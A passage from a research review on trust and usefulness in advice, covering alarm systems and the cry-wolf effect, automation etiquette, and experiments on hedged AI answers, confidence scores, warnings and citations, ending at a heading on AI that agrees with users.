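The researchers had some reason to combine their questions. In the stock-trader experiment, ratings of who was most credible, competent, thoughtful and trustworthy were very closely correlated, with a reliability coefficient of .95 out of a possible 1. A halo effect may explain part of this. The researchers did not ask about usefulness. It might have correlated with the other ratings too, or it might have diverged from trust, as it did for the students who found ChatGPT helpful with small tasks but would not depend on it for important ones.

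Önkal and Bolger's participants found single numbers the least useful format, while most of the students in Teigen and colleagues' experiment thought that the hydrologist who gave a single number sounded more certain than the one who gave a range. Together, these findings do not show that people trust single numbers more but find them less useful, because an adviser can sound certain without being trusted, and the studies differed in their participants, tasks and descriptions of the ranges.

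## What did studies of alarms and automated decision aids find?

The human advisers in these experiments had to choose how precise to be, and the designers of an alarm must similarly decide how much evidence should set it off. An alarm gives about the simplest advice possible, since it either sounds or stays silent, and researchers have long studied what operators do in each case. Their experiments often record trust, behavior and performance separately, so they can show when one changes without the others, but they seldom measure how useful people find the alarm.

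### Why a good alarm is often false

A baggage scanner cannot perfectly separate dangerous bags from safe ones, because some safe bags look suspicious and some dangerous bags look ordinary. Its designers set a threshold for how suspicious a bag must look to set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous bags but also flags more safe ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, note that designers often choose a low threshold so that the alarm misses nothing, which inevitably causes many false alarms.

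The share of alarms that are true depends on the hit rate (how many dangerous bags set off the alarm), the false alarm rate (how many safe bags do) and the base rate (how many bags are dangerous in the first place):

share of alarms that are true = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) works through an example of an airport scanner with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, where 1 percent of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and 95 of those set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 safe bags, 495 also set it off. So only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are true.

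Suppose the designers now want the same scanner to catch 99 percent of threats. If the readings for safe and dangerous bags follow bell curves of equal width, the false alarm rate rises to about 17 percent. The scanner then catches four more threats but raises about 1,165 more false alarms, and fewer than 6 percent of its alarms are true. The change is still worthwhile if missing a threat is more than about 290 times as bad as searching a safe bag, which may well be the case at an airport.

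Even the original scanner gives a security officer a lot of information, because the chance that a bag contains a threat is about 1 in 6 after an alarm and about 1 in 1,900 after silence. But an officer who opens every bag that sets off the alarm will find nothing five times out of six, so the alarm can lose people's trust even though it is valuable.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting it

Researchers in this field call acting on an alarm *compliance*. They use *reliance* more narrowly than elsewhere, to mean not acting, or not taking precautions, while the alarm is silent. An officer complies with the alarm by searching every bag that sets it off, and relies on it by letting the rest through without a search.

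Frequent false alarms make people comply less with an alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) found that a loss of trust did not explain this effect. They had 56 people play the operator of a chemical plant. A red light meant that a container might be faulty, and participants had to decide whether to repair it without being able to check it first. At the same time, they did sums to order chemicals, and they earned money for doing both tasks well.

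The alarm had the same hit rate (80 percent) and false alarm rate (40 percent) in every group. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed, from 5 to 80 percent, so 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true. Participants first practiced on 100 containers, hearing a sound after each mistake, and then rated their trust in the alarms.

The more often alarms were true, the more often people acted on them. People whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time acted on more than 90 percent of them. Trust was also highest in those two groups, but it was lowest when half the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10 or 30 percent were. People's estimates of how often alarms were true correlated .65 with how often they acted. Trust correlated only .35 with how often they acted, and it did not account for the link between their estimates and their behavior.

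Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. An alarm that is nearly always false is easier to deal with than one that is true half the time. But by Mayer and colleagues' definition, being able to predict someone is not the same as trusting them. The U shape is also tentative, because each group had only ten to twelve people and the analysis did not test the rise at the low end separately.

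The behavior was not entirely rational either. When few of their alarms were true, people acted on roughly the share that they believed to be true. If 30 percent of alarms are true, someone who acts on a random 30 percent of them makes the right choice 58 percent of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 70 percent of the time. People may have been reluctant to ignore every alarm because they would then never repair a fault that the alarm had caught, although the experiment penalized ignoring a true alarm and acting on a false one equally.

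False alarms can also change what people do when the alarm is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) varied how often alarms were correct and how often silence was correct. Compliance with alarms depended only on how often alarms were correct. Reliance on silence depended on both, even though the share of correct alarms has no bearing on whether silence is safe. Meyer and colleagues call compliance and reliance "separate, but related, forms of trust". The effect of false alarms on reliance appeared in people's behavior, measured by response times and how much evidence they needed before acting, but not in their own estimates of confidence.

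### Alarms that grade their own certainty

Designers can reduce the cry-wolf effect by making alarms show how likely a danger is. A *likelihood alarm* might show red when a fault is probable and yellow when it is only possible, while an ordinary two-state alarm shows red for both. False yellow warnings may also do less damage, because a warning of a possible fault is not exactly wrong when there is none.

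Wiczorek and colleagues describe another experiment, by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which people acted on about 70 percent of the alarms from a two-state system, where 43 percent of alarms were true. With a likelihood alarm, they acted on 99 percent of red alarms, 88 percent of which were true, and 31 percent of yellow warnings, 29 percent of which were true. They acted on fewer alerts overall with the likelihood alarm, 47 percent, but were better at choosing which ones to act on.

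Wiczorek and colleagues then gave 44 students one of three systems in the same simulated plant. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The two-state system showed them all in red, the three-state system divided them into red and yellow, and the four-state system added amber in between. The last two columns below are estimates of the resulting mistakes, assuming students chose at random among alerts of the same color.

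| System | Alerts students acted on | Needless repairs (estimate) | Faults ignored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Three states | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Four states | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

The estimates fit what Wiczorek and colleagues found. Students made fewer wrong decisions with three states than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. This is a serious limitation because missing a fault is usually the more dangerous mistake. The yellow warnings still contained about half of the faults the three-state system caught, and students ignored most of them.

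The students did the ordering task equally well with all three systems. In the other experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, the likelihood alarm had helped with that task too, perhaps because people there acted on more of the two-state alarms, so the likelihood alarm could save them more time. It is unclear whether the fourth state itself helped, because students treated yellow almost like green. A two-state alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

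These results concern behavior and performance, and Wiczorek and colleagues did not ask the 44 students about trust. According to Du and colleagues, studies of likelihood alarms have generally found that people trust and depend on the more certain alerts more. That finding compares alerts within one system, so it does not show whether grading alerts makes people trust the system more.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared three aids for searching X-ray images of subway baggage. One was a two-state alarm, one was a likelihood alarm with four levels from "safe" to "danger", and one hid the images it judged safe. The aids were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. At 70 percent, participants rated the likelihood alarm higher on competence, faith and reliability. At 90 percent, they expressed the most trust in the system that hid images.

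Performance followed a different pattern. The researchers measured how well people told dangerous bags from safe ones, separately from how readily they called any bag dangerous. With the two-state alarm, this ability rose steadily with the aid's accuracy. With the likelihood alarm, it rose between 70 and 80 percent accuracy and fell at 90 percent. The researchers explain that grades distract people when the aid is nearly always right. However, they analyzed data from only 18 participants, with six different people at each level of accuracy, so one or two weak screeners could have produced the apparent fall at 90 percent. The same caution applies to the trust ratings.

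### Telling people how accurate an aid is

Designers can also state how accurate an aid is. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe, which Du and colleagues summarize, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with help from either an automated aid or a human one. Afterward, half of them learned how many errors the aid had made. Everyone then rated the aid's performance and decided whether to rely on it for ten of the slides, chosen at random. Those who knew the number of errors rated the aid more favorably, whether it was human or automated.

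Dzindolet and colleagues were interested in the *perceived utility* of such aids, which is close to perceived usefulness. Rating an aid's performance is not quite the same as rating its utility, because an aid is useful only if people do better with it than without it. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time would help someone who is right 70 percent of the time, but might not help someone who is right 90 percent of the time. Still, the result suggests that people who have seen an aid make mistakes may judge it too harshly until they learn how many it made in total.

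The kind of accuracy figure people are given also matters. Du and colleagues asked 60 students to keep a drifting circle centered with a joystick while a detector searched drone photographs for people. Students could see only the circle or the photographs at one time, so they lost points on the joystick task when they checked the detector. Each student used two detectors, one more accurate than the other, and each of three groups learned a different kind of figure about them. One group learned that the better detector was right 90 percent of the time overall. Another learned that it was right 78 percent of the time when it sounded an alarm and 97 percent of the time when it stayed silent. The third learned that it caught 93 percent of threats and stayed silent for 89 percent of safe scenes.

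All three descriptions fit the same detector. Du and colleagues counted compliance and reliance only when students did not check the photographs. In each cell below, the number before the slash is for the less accurate detector.

| What students knew | Trust, out of 100 | Compliance | Reliance on silence | Total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the detector was right overall | 53 / 77 | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
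| How often its alarms and silences were right | 53 / 72 | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| How often it caught threats and stayed silent for safe scenes | 59 / 70 | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

The description had no significant effect on trust or compliance, but it had a large effect on how much students relied on silence. Students who knew how often silence was right could keep working on the joystick task. Students who knew the hit rate also needed the base rate to work this out, and nobody had told them what it was. They checked the photographs much more often and had the lowest total scores. They lost points on the joystick task, since all three groups found threats about equally well.

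This comes close to a divergence between trust and reliance, because only the description of the detector changed. But each group had about 20 students, and their average trust ratings were uncertain by several points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points out of 100. Du and colleagues suggest that a single rating may have been too crude a measure of trust. They also suggest that, because students saw the outcome of every trial, they may have based their trust on how well the detector worked rather than on how the researchers had described it.

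Boredom is a more mundane explanation for the small differences in compliance. Some students said the joystick task was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs, even when this was not the best strategy. They could therefore check an alarm even if they thought it was probably right.

### Automation etiquette

Some researchers have changed how an aid interacts with people while keeping its accuracy the same. They were studying *automation etiquette*, or how well a machine follows the conventions that smooth dealings between people. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, studied it in machines that make little attempt to seem like people. Their 16 participants, a mix of pilots and non-pilots, used an aid to diagnose engine faults in a flight simulator. The aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time, and its communication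 style was either patient or interruptive.

Participants diagnosed faults better and trusted the aid more when it was patient rather than interruptive. With a patient aid that was right 60 percent of the time, they diagnosed faults nearly as well as with an interruptive aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Patience raised trust without making the aid's advice more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants trust to track accuracy. But some of the extra trust was deserved, since participants did perform better with the patient aid.

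Parasuraman and Miller's experiment cannot separate the effect of courtesy from the effect of having time to think, because it had only 16 participants and the automation's manner also changed the timing of its messages. People may have worked better because they felt respected, or because interruptions took less of their attention away from the task. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) tested a device that used brain and heart sensors to estimate how busy a soldier was. When the soldier was overloaded, the device sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text. This improved performance on the main task but reduced awareness of the secondary ones. So withholding interruptions can help or harm people regardless of how they feel about the device.

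Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, tested politeness and rudeness without interruptions, using a simple on-screen aid with no voice or face. The analysis covered 204 students, who matched taxis to the nearest customers or, in a version meant to feel more serious, friendly military units to the nearest enemies. The aid was right 60 or 80 percent of the time, and it either listed the possible pairs in no particular order or ranked them from best to worst. After each answer, students saw polite or rude feedback. A polite message after a mistake would apologize and say "you will get the next one", while a rude one might say that the student had cost the company the fare.

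Rude feedback improved performance in some conditions, although Guyton had expected polite feedback to do so. In the taxi task, students were right 68.9 percent of the time with rude feedback and 64.3 percent with polite feedback. There was no such difference in the military task. Students also made better use of the ranked list when the feedback was rude, with 73.6 percent correct against 71.1 percent. However, they found the work more demanding with rude feedback, mainly in the military task.

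Rudeness hardly affected total trust, which averaged between 222 and 225 out of 400 in all four combinations of manner and task. The total came from four questions, including how much students used the aid and how confident they were that they could manage without it. With the ranked list, students who got rude feedback reported using the aid more (59.8 out of 100, against 53.0) and were less confident of managing without it (62.8 against 66.7). Because these differences go in opposite directions, they would partly cancel out in the total.

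Guyton counts the polite group's higher self-confidence as partial support for the prediction that politeness raises trust, but confidence that one can do without an aid is not trust in the aid. Rude feedback seems to have made students less sure of themselves and more inclined to use the help. The published version, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, describes the results in much this way, in terms of reliance and self-confidence. It reports that rudeness improved performance with the most capable aid, which ranked the options and was right 80 percent of the time.

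The rude messages may have helped because they were clearer, rather than because they were rude. They were often shorter than the polite ones, and after mistakes they appeared in red with exclamation marks. The thesis also appears to have treated the four blocks of trials that each student completed as if they came from different students, which makes differences between the polite and rude groups look more certain than they are.

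The two etiquette experiments do not really contradict each other. Parasuraman and Miller's impolite aid interrupted people while they were working, whereas Guyton's criticized them after they had answered, which may have upset them but did not interrupt their reasoning.

### Which findings apply to chatbots

The arithmetic of false alarms applies to any adviser, because it does not depend on psychology. If a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor at the slightest sign of serious illness, and few of the people who ask are seriously ill, most of those recommendations will be unnecessary. Making it more cautious will catch a few more serious cases but add many more needless visits.

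Du and colleagues' finding about accuracy figures probably applies to chatbots too. They point out that doctors often learn how many infected patients a new test detects, when they need to know how likely a patient with a positive result is to be infected. A person who reads that a chatbot catches 95 percent of errors in contracts could make the same mistake, since they still would not know how likely a clause it flags is to be wrong.

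People may not act on a chatbot's expressions of doubt as sensibly as Wiczorek and colleagues' students acted on colored lights. The students practiced on 100 containers, heard a sound after each mistake, and then learned the true share of correct alerts for each color. Chatbot users ask about a different matter each time and often never find out whether the answer was right. Yellow also meant the same thing every time, whereas "I think" may not mean the same chance of error in an answer about tax as in one about gardening.

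Du and colleagues did not find an effect on trust, but for the same reason, that result may not apply to chatbots. If the students based their trust on the results they saw, users who see no results have little to judge by except things like the wording of the answer. An adviser's manner could therefore affect trust in a chatbot more than it did in a threat detector.

The etiquette experiments do not settle which manner would have that effect. They used machines with few human features, and people expect more courtesy from technology that seems human, as Guyton notes of voice assistants, so politeness might matter more in a chatbot. But most chatbots wait for the user to finish, so the interruptions in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment more closely resemble those of AI agents that break into someone's work to ask for approval or raise a problem. Too many needless interruptions from such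 agents could bring back the cry-wolf effect.

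## What happens when an AI adviser admits uncertainty?

A chatbot can express doubt without interrupting the user, by opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Such hedges could plausibly make answers seem less useful, because they give the user less to act on. They might also increase trust by showing that the chatbot does not claim to know everything, although Gaertig and Simmons's participants thought less of human advisers who said they were not sure. Researchers have since tested hedges, confidence scores and general warnings from AI, but have rarely asked people how useful they found the answers.

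### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from replies that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The fourth group had no AI.

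The three AI groups saw the same eight answers, four right and four wrong. The first group saw them without hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

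In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no hedges.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 75%* | 78% | 58%* |
| Correct final answers | 64% | 73%* | 68% | 74%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
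| Willingness to depend on the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and made them more accurate. The hedges also made people less willing to depend on the AI, but hardly changed their beliefs about whether it was trustworthy.

Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures when Kim and colleagues compared whole groups. Within the impersonal group, though, people agreed with 71 percent of hedged answers and 85 percent of unhedged ones. The two kinds of hedge may have different effects because they suggest different causes for the uncertainty. When participants explained why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.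 This resembles the distinction between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice in research on human advisers.

The hedges appeared at random, so they could improve accuracy only by prompting people to think again or look elsewhere. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. A first-person hedge raised their accuracy from 44 to 52 percent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92 to 89 percent when the AI was right.

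Since the AI was right only half the time, the gain outweighed the loss. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, random hedges would leave them with about two fewer correct answers for every hundred the AI hedged. Random first-person hedges would help only if the AI was right less than about 74 percent of the time. For impersonal hedges, which caused a larger loss when the AI was right, the limit is about 57 percent. These limits are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest the benefit might not carry over to a more accurate assistant.

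Some of the benefit may also have come from answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent across all the AI's wrong answers for the group that never saw a hedge. Occasional first-person hedges may have made people warier of everything the AI told them. The impersonal group showed no such effect and was right 33 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and did not hedge.

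### Competence and honesty

Kim and colleagues did not ask whether the AI was useful. The closest statement in their questionnaire was that it was "competent and effective in answering questions". Their appendix gives the results for each statement, which come closer to testing whether hedges reduce usefulness and increase trust. Higher scores are more favorable throughout, including for two statements originally worded negatively.

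| Statement about the AI, rated 1 to 5 | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and effective | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Capable and proficient | 3.91 | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| Honest | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Truthful | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.85 |
| Comfortable to depend on for an important question | 2.75 | 2.36 | 3.06 |

When the AI used first-person hedges, both competence ratings fell by about 0.2, while the ratings for honesty and truthfulness rose by 0.05 and 0.15. These changes partly canceled out, which helps explain why the average belief in the AI's trustworthiness barely moved. This is the predicted pattern if we treat competence as a measure of usefulness and honesty as a measure of trust. But each of the four differences is less than twice its standard error, so any of them could easily be due to chance. People also became less comfortable depending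 on the AI for an important question, which is closer to Lee and See's idea of trust than an honesty rating is.

Impersonal hedges did better. The AI's truthfulness rating rose by 0.40, about two and a half times the standard error, and its competence ratings stayed about the same. If the difference is real, impersonal hedges increase trust without making the AI less useful. However, the appendix has data for more than thirty such comparisons, and a few would probably look this good or nearly so by chance.

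First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence immediately, but participants could not see the gain in accuracy. People who rate answers as they arrive, as labelers do when they compare responses for AI training, could therefore give a hedged answer a lower rating even when the hedge would help a user.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

Many chatbots display the same warning under every conversation, usually some version of "AI can make mistakes". The warning can make people more cautious, but it can't help them tell a right answer from a wrong one, because it appears with both.

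In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings on 500 Americans. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of AI with an example from a conversation about health. Some read about general AI risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read an explanation of the mechanisms behind the risks, for example that a chatbot generates text by probability. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and answered questions about AI assistants in general.

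Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards. It was lower on all four parts of the scale, which covered beliefs about the AI's character and competence, willingness to rely on it, willingness to share personal information, and willingness to follow its advice. Warnings about health lowered trust more than general warnings. Explaining the mechanisms had no clear additional effect.

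Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health questions. Confidence was 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 among those who had read the cards, not a significant difference. The estimate rules out more than a tiny improvement (0.07 standard deviations), but not a modest decline. So people were warned to trust AI less but did not feel better able to judge when to use it. An exploratory analysis suggests that people who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, perhaps because they could connect the risks with what they already knew.

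These results do not support the idea that admitting fallibility earns trust. The belief items on the scale included one on whether AI assistants are effective in providing health information, which is close to usefulness, and others on their honesty and concern for the user. Ratings on these items fell along with willingness to follow the advice, so usefulness and trust probably fell together. But the cards came from the researchers and described AI's faults at length. A chatbot that acknowledges a doubt unprompted might make a better impression.

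The warnings put people off AI more for some purposes than for others. People who had read the cards were less inclined to choose AI over ordinary web search for medical questions and help with impairments, but they still preferred AI for emotional companionship.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), which studied warnings that appear while someone is using a chatbot, had a different result for trust. After using the warnings, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust ratings for chatbots did not change correspondingly. Of the 32 people whose trust rating stayed the same, 19 still described becoming more cautious or critical. An overall trust rating may be too coarse to capture this change, or people may trust a tool as much as before while checking individual answers more carefully.

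### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

A chatbot can improve on a general warning only if it can estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have this information and whether it reaches readers. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for difficult multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. They measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer being correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

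Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their estimates were also much worse than the models' own probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one randomly chosen answer of each kind, the models assigned the correct one a higher probability between 75 and 78 percent of the time. Readers did so only 59 or 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

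In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct closely followed this wording. The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and some answers had no explanation. Longer explanations made readers more confident that an answer was correct, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with none.

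Steyvers and colleagues then used the data from their second experiment to ask what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases where a model happened to write "not sure" with low confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium confidence or "sure" with high confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

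Yet people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Someone who knows that an answer is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three options is right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time on those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could make better use of a hedge, because they could search the internet and because rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the other.

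### Hedges that follow the chance of error

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared ideal hedges with ones that a model could produce on its own. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The person cannot see the board, so a reply such as "I placed the pink piece" may hide that there were two pink pieces. In an experiment, 210 people read these exchanges, judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece, and said what they would do next.

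With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78 percent of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. With these changes, participants accepted 36 percent of wrong placements and 74 percent of correct ones. This is a best case, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. Some of the improvement came from the descriptions, which let participants compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted.

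A real assistant would have to place its hedges using its own uncertainty. In this task, that uncertainty was a poor guide, ranking an error as more doubtful than a correct placement only about 55 percent of the time. When Poelitz and colleagues used it to place the hedges, participants deferred to them without making better decisions, and turned down more correct placements. (Poelitz and colleagues also describe Kim and colleagues' hedges as failing to improve accuracy, but the first-person hedges did improve it.)

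Models are better at spotting their own errors in answers to factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of such answers and finds that models' confidence is higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one typically 70 to 85 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but in one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time still has to withhold over half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent.

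If this model answered 100 questions, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong. After withholding the doubtful answers, it would give at most 37 correct answers and about 2 wrong ones. Users could depend on nearly all its answers, but it would leave most questions unanswered. This conflict between usefulness and trust is clearer than any in the questionnaires, although it concerns actual reliability rather than people's ratings.

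If the AI hedged its doubtful answers instead of withholding them, people would still get the information. But more than 60 percent of the hedged answers would be correct, so people could learn to ignore the hedges, as they can with alarms that are usually false.

### Marking or hiding the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones, and a hedge at the start does not show which one is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three more specific ways to show uncertainty, using medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study and an AI that was again right half the time. The 192 participants were in four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against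 it, each with its own score. The fourth saw each word of the answer highlighted in red, with a darker shade where the model had been less sure of the word.

Marking individual words increased how often people agreed with the AI from 67 percent of the time to 73 percent. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the marking did not improve accuracy. The diagram did not change agreement, but it made people check less. People who saw it opened a link for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those given no uncertainty information, and did a web search for 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. They were also less confident in their final answers.

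None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent, or changed people's trust ratings. Trust and behavior therefore diverged, although groups of 48 are too small to rule out modest effects on trust. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the same AI, which can be confident and wrong, so relying on them was a poor substitute for checking. Besides differing in level of detail, the diagram laid out arguments on both sides, unlike the other displays, and this may have made it look like a finished investigation.

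People can misread a simple score in much the same way. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Even someone who reads every marking correctly has to decide which doubts matter for the task, a problem *U-Lens* (2026) raises about long answers.

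Another option is to leave out the doubtful parts. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read short AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43 percent of the facts were wrong. Some participants read the original text, and others read it with either the false parts or the true parts highlighted. For others, the researchers replaced the false parts with an ellipsis or made them vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

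| Rating, out of 5 | Original | False parts highlighted | True parts highlighted | False parts removed | False parts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Completeness of the answer | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |

Removing the errors or making them vague raised trust, while highlighting them did not. The vague biographies seemed about as complete as the originals, which is surprising given how much people liked precision in Yaniv and Foster's experiments. Biographies with gaps where errors had been removed were rated least complete. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, a real difference could have gone undetected.

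The edited biographies were more accurate, so the extra trust does not show that people admire a cautious style. Human fact-checkers had identified the errors, and Do and Geyer corrected the vague versions by hand. A system that had to find its own errors would remove some true statements and leave some false ones, and readers could no longer see where it had been uncertain. The experiment does show that pointing out errors precisely is not enough to earn trust. Readers may reasonably have wondered why the AI included statements that it flagged as doubtful.

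### Hedges and citations together

Chatbots increasingly cite sources, and a citation can undo the effect of a hedge by making an answer look well supported. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes earlier findings that people tend to trust answers with references, even irrelevant or made-up ones, and that trust usually drops once they check them. But many people do not check. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that if the title of a link agreed with the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

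An AI that admits uncertainty might prompt people to open the source it cites. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half came with a citation irrelevant to the question. Participants opened the source for 70 percent of the hedged answers and 30 percent of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58 percent of answers with a relevant source and 16 percent of those with an irrelevant one.

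The sample was so small that these results are only suggestive, and some of them are hard to reconcile. Together with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that when participants had not opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62 percent of answers with a relevant one. Without opening the source, they should not have been able to tell whether it was relevant. Kim and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that hedges did not significantly affect how often people clicked links. But their participants could also search the web, while Sohn and colleagues' participants could check only the cited source.

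Even if hedges lead people to sources, a relevant source does not prove that an answer is correct. Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, but they report how often people accepted answers, not how often people ended up right. More generally, people's trust is an unreliable guide to an answer's quality. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared a better and a worse answer to the same query, before and after seeing an explanation, and did not always trust the better one more.

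### When people learn whether the answer was right

Hedges and confidence scores may matter less once people can judge an answer by its result. Warren and colleagues tested this by showing 5,151 people a chatbot's response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some people saw the response with an indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage, a note on its sources or wording that reflected the AI's confidence, and others did not. They rated the response's accuracy, whether it gave enough information, how much they trusted the chatbot and how they felt about it. They rated these again after learning whether the response was correct.

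The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings, but it disappeared once people knew whether the response was correct. Chatbot users often don't find out whether a response is correct, so the small first effect could be the only one that influences them. People were skeptical of medical responses whichever indicator they saw.

In the interviews, participants said they could accept an AI that expressed low confidence and turned out to be right, but that high confidence in a wrong answer would be serious. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." In the experiment, however, once people learned that a response was wrong, confidence indicators no longer affected their ratings. The interviewees may have been wrong about how they would react. It may also take repeated mistakes to produce that reaction, since the confident advisers rated so poorly in Sah and colleagues'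 study had been wrong about five photographs in a row.

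## Do people trust an AI that agrees with them?

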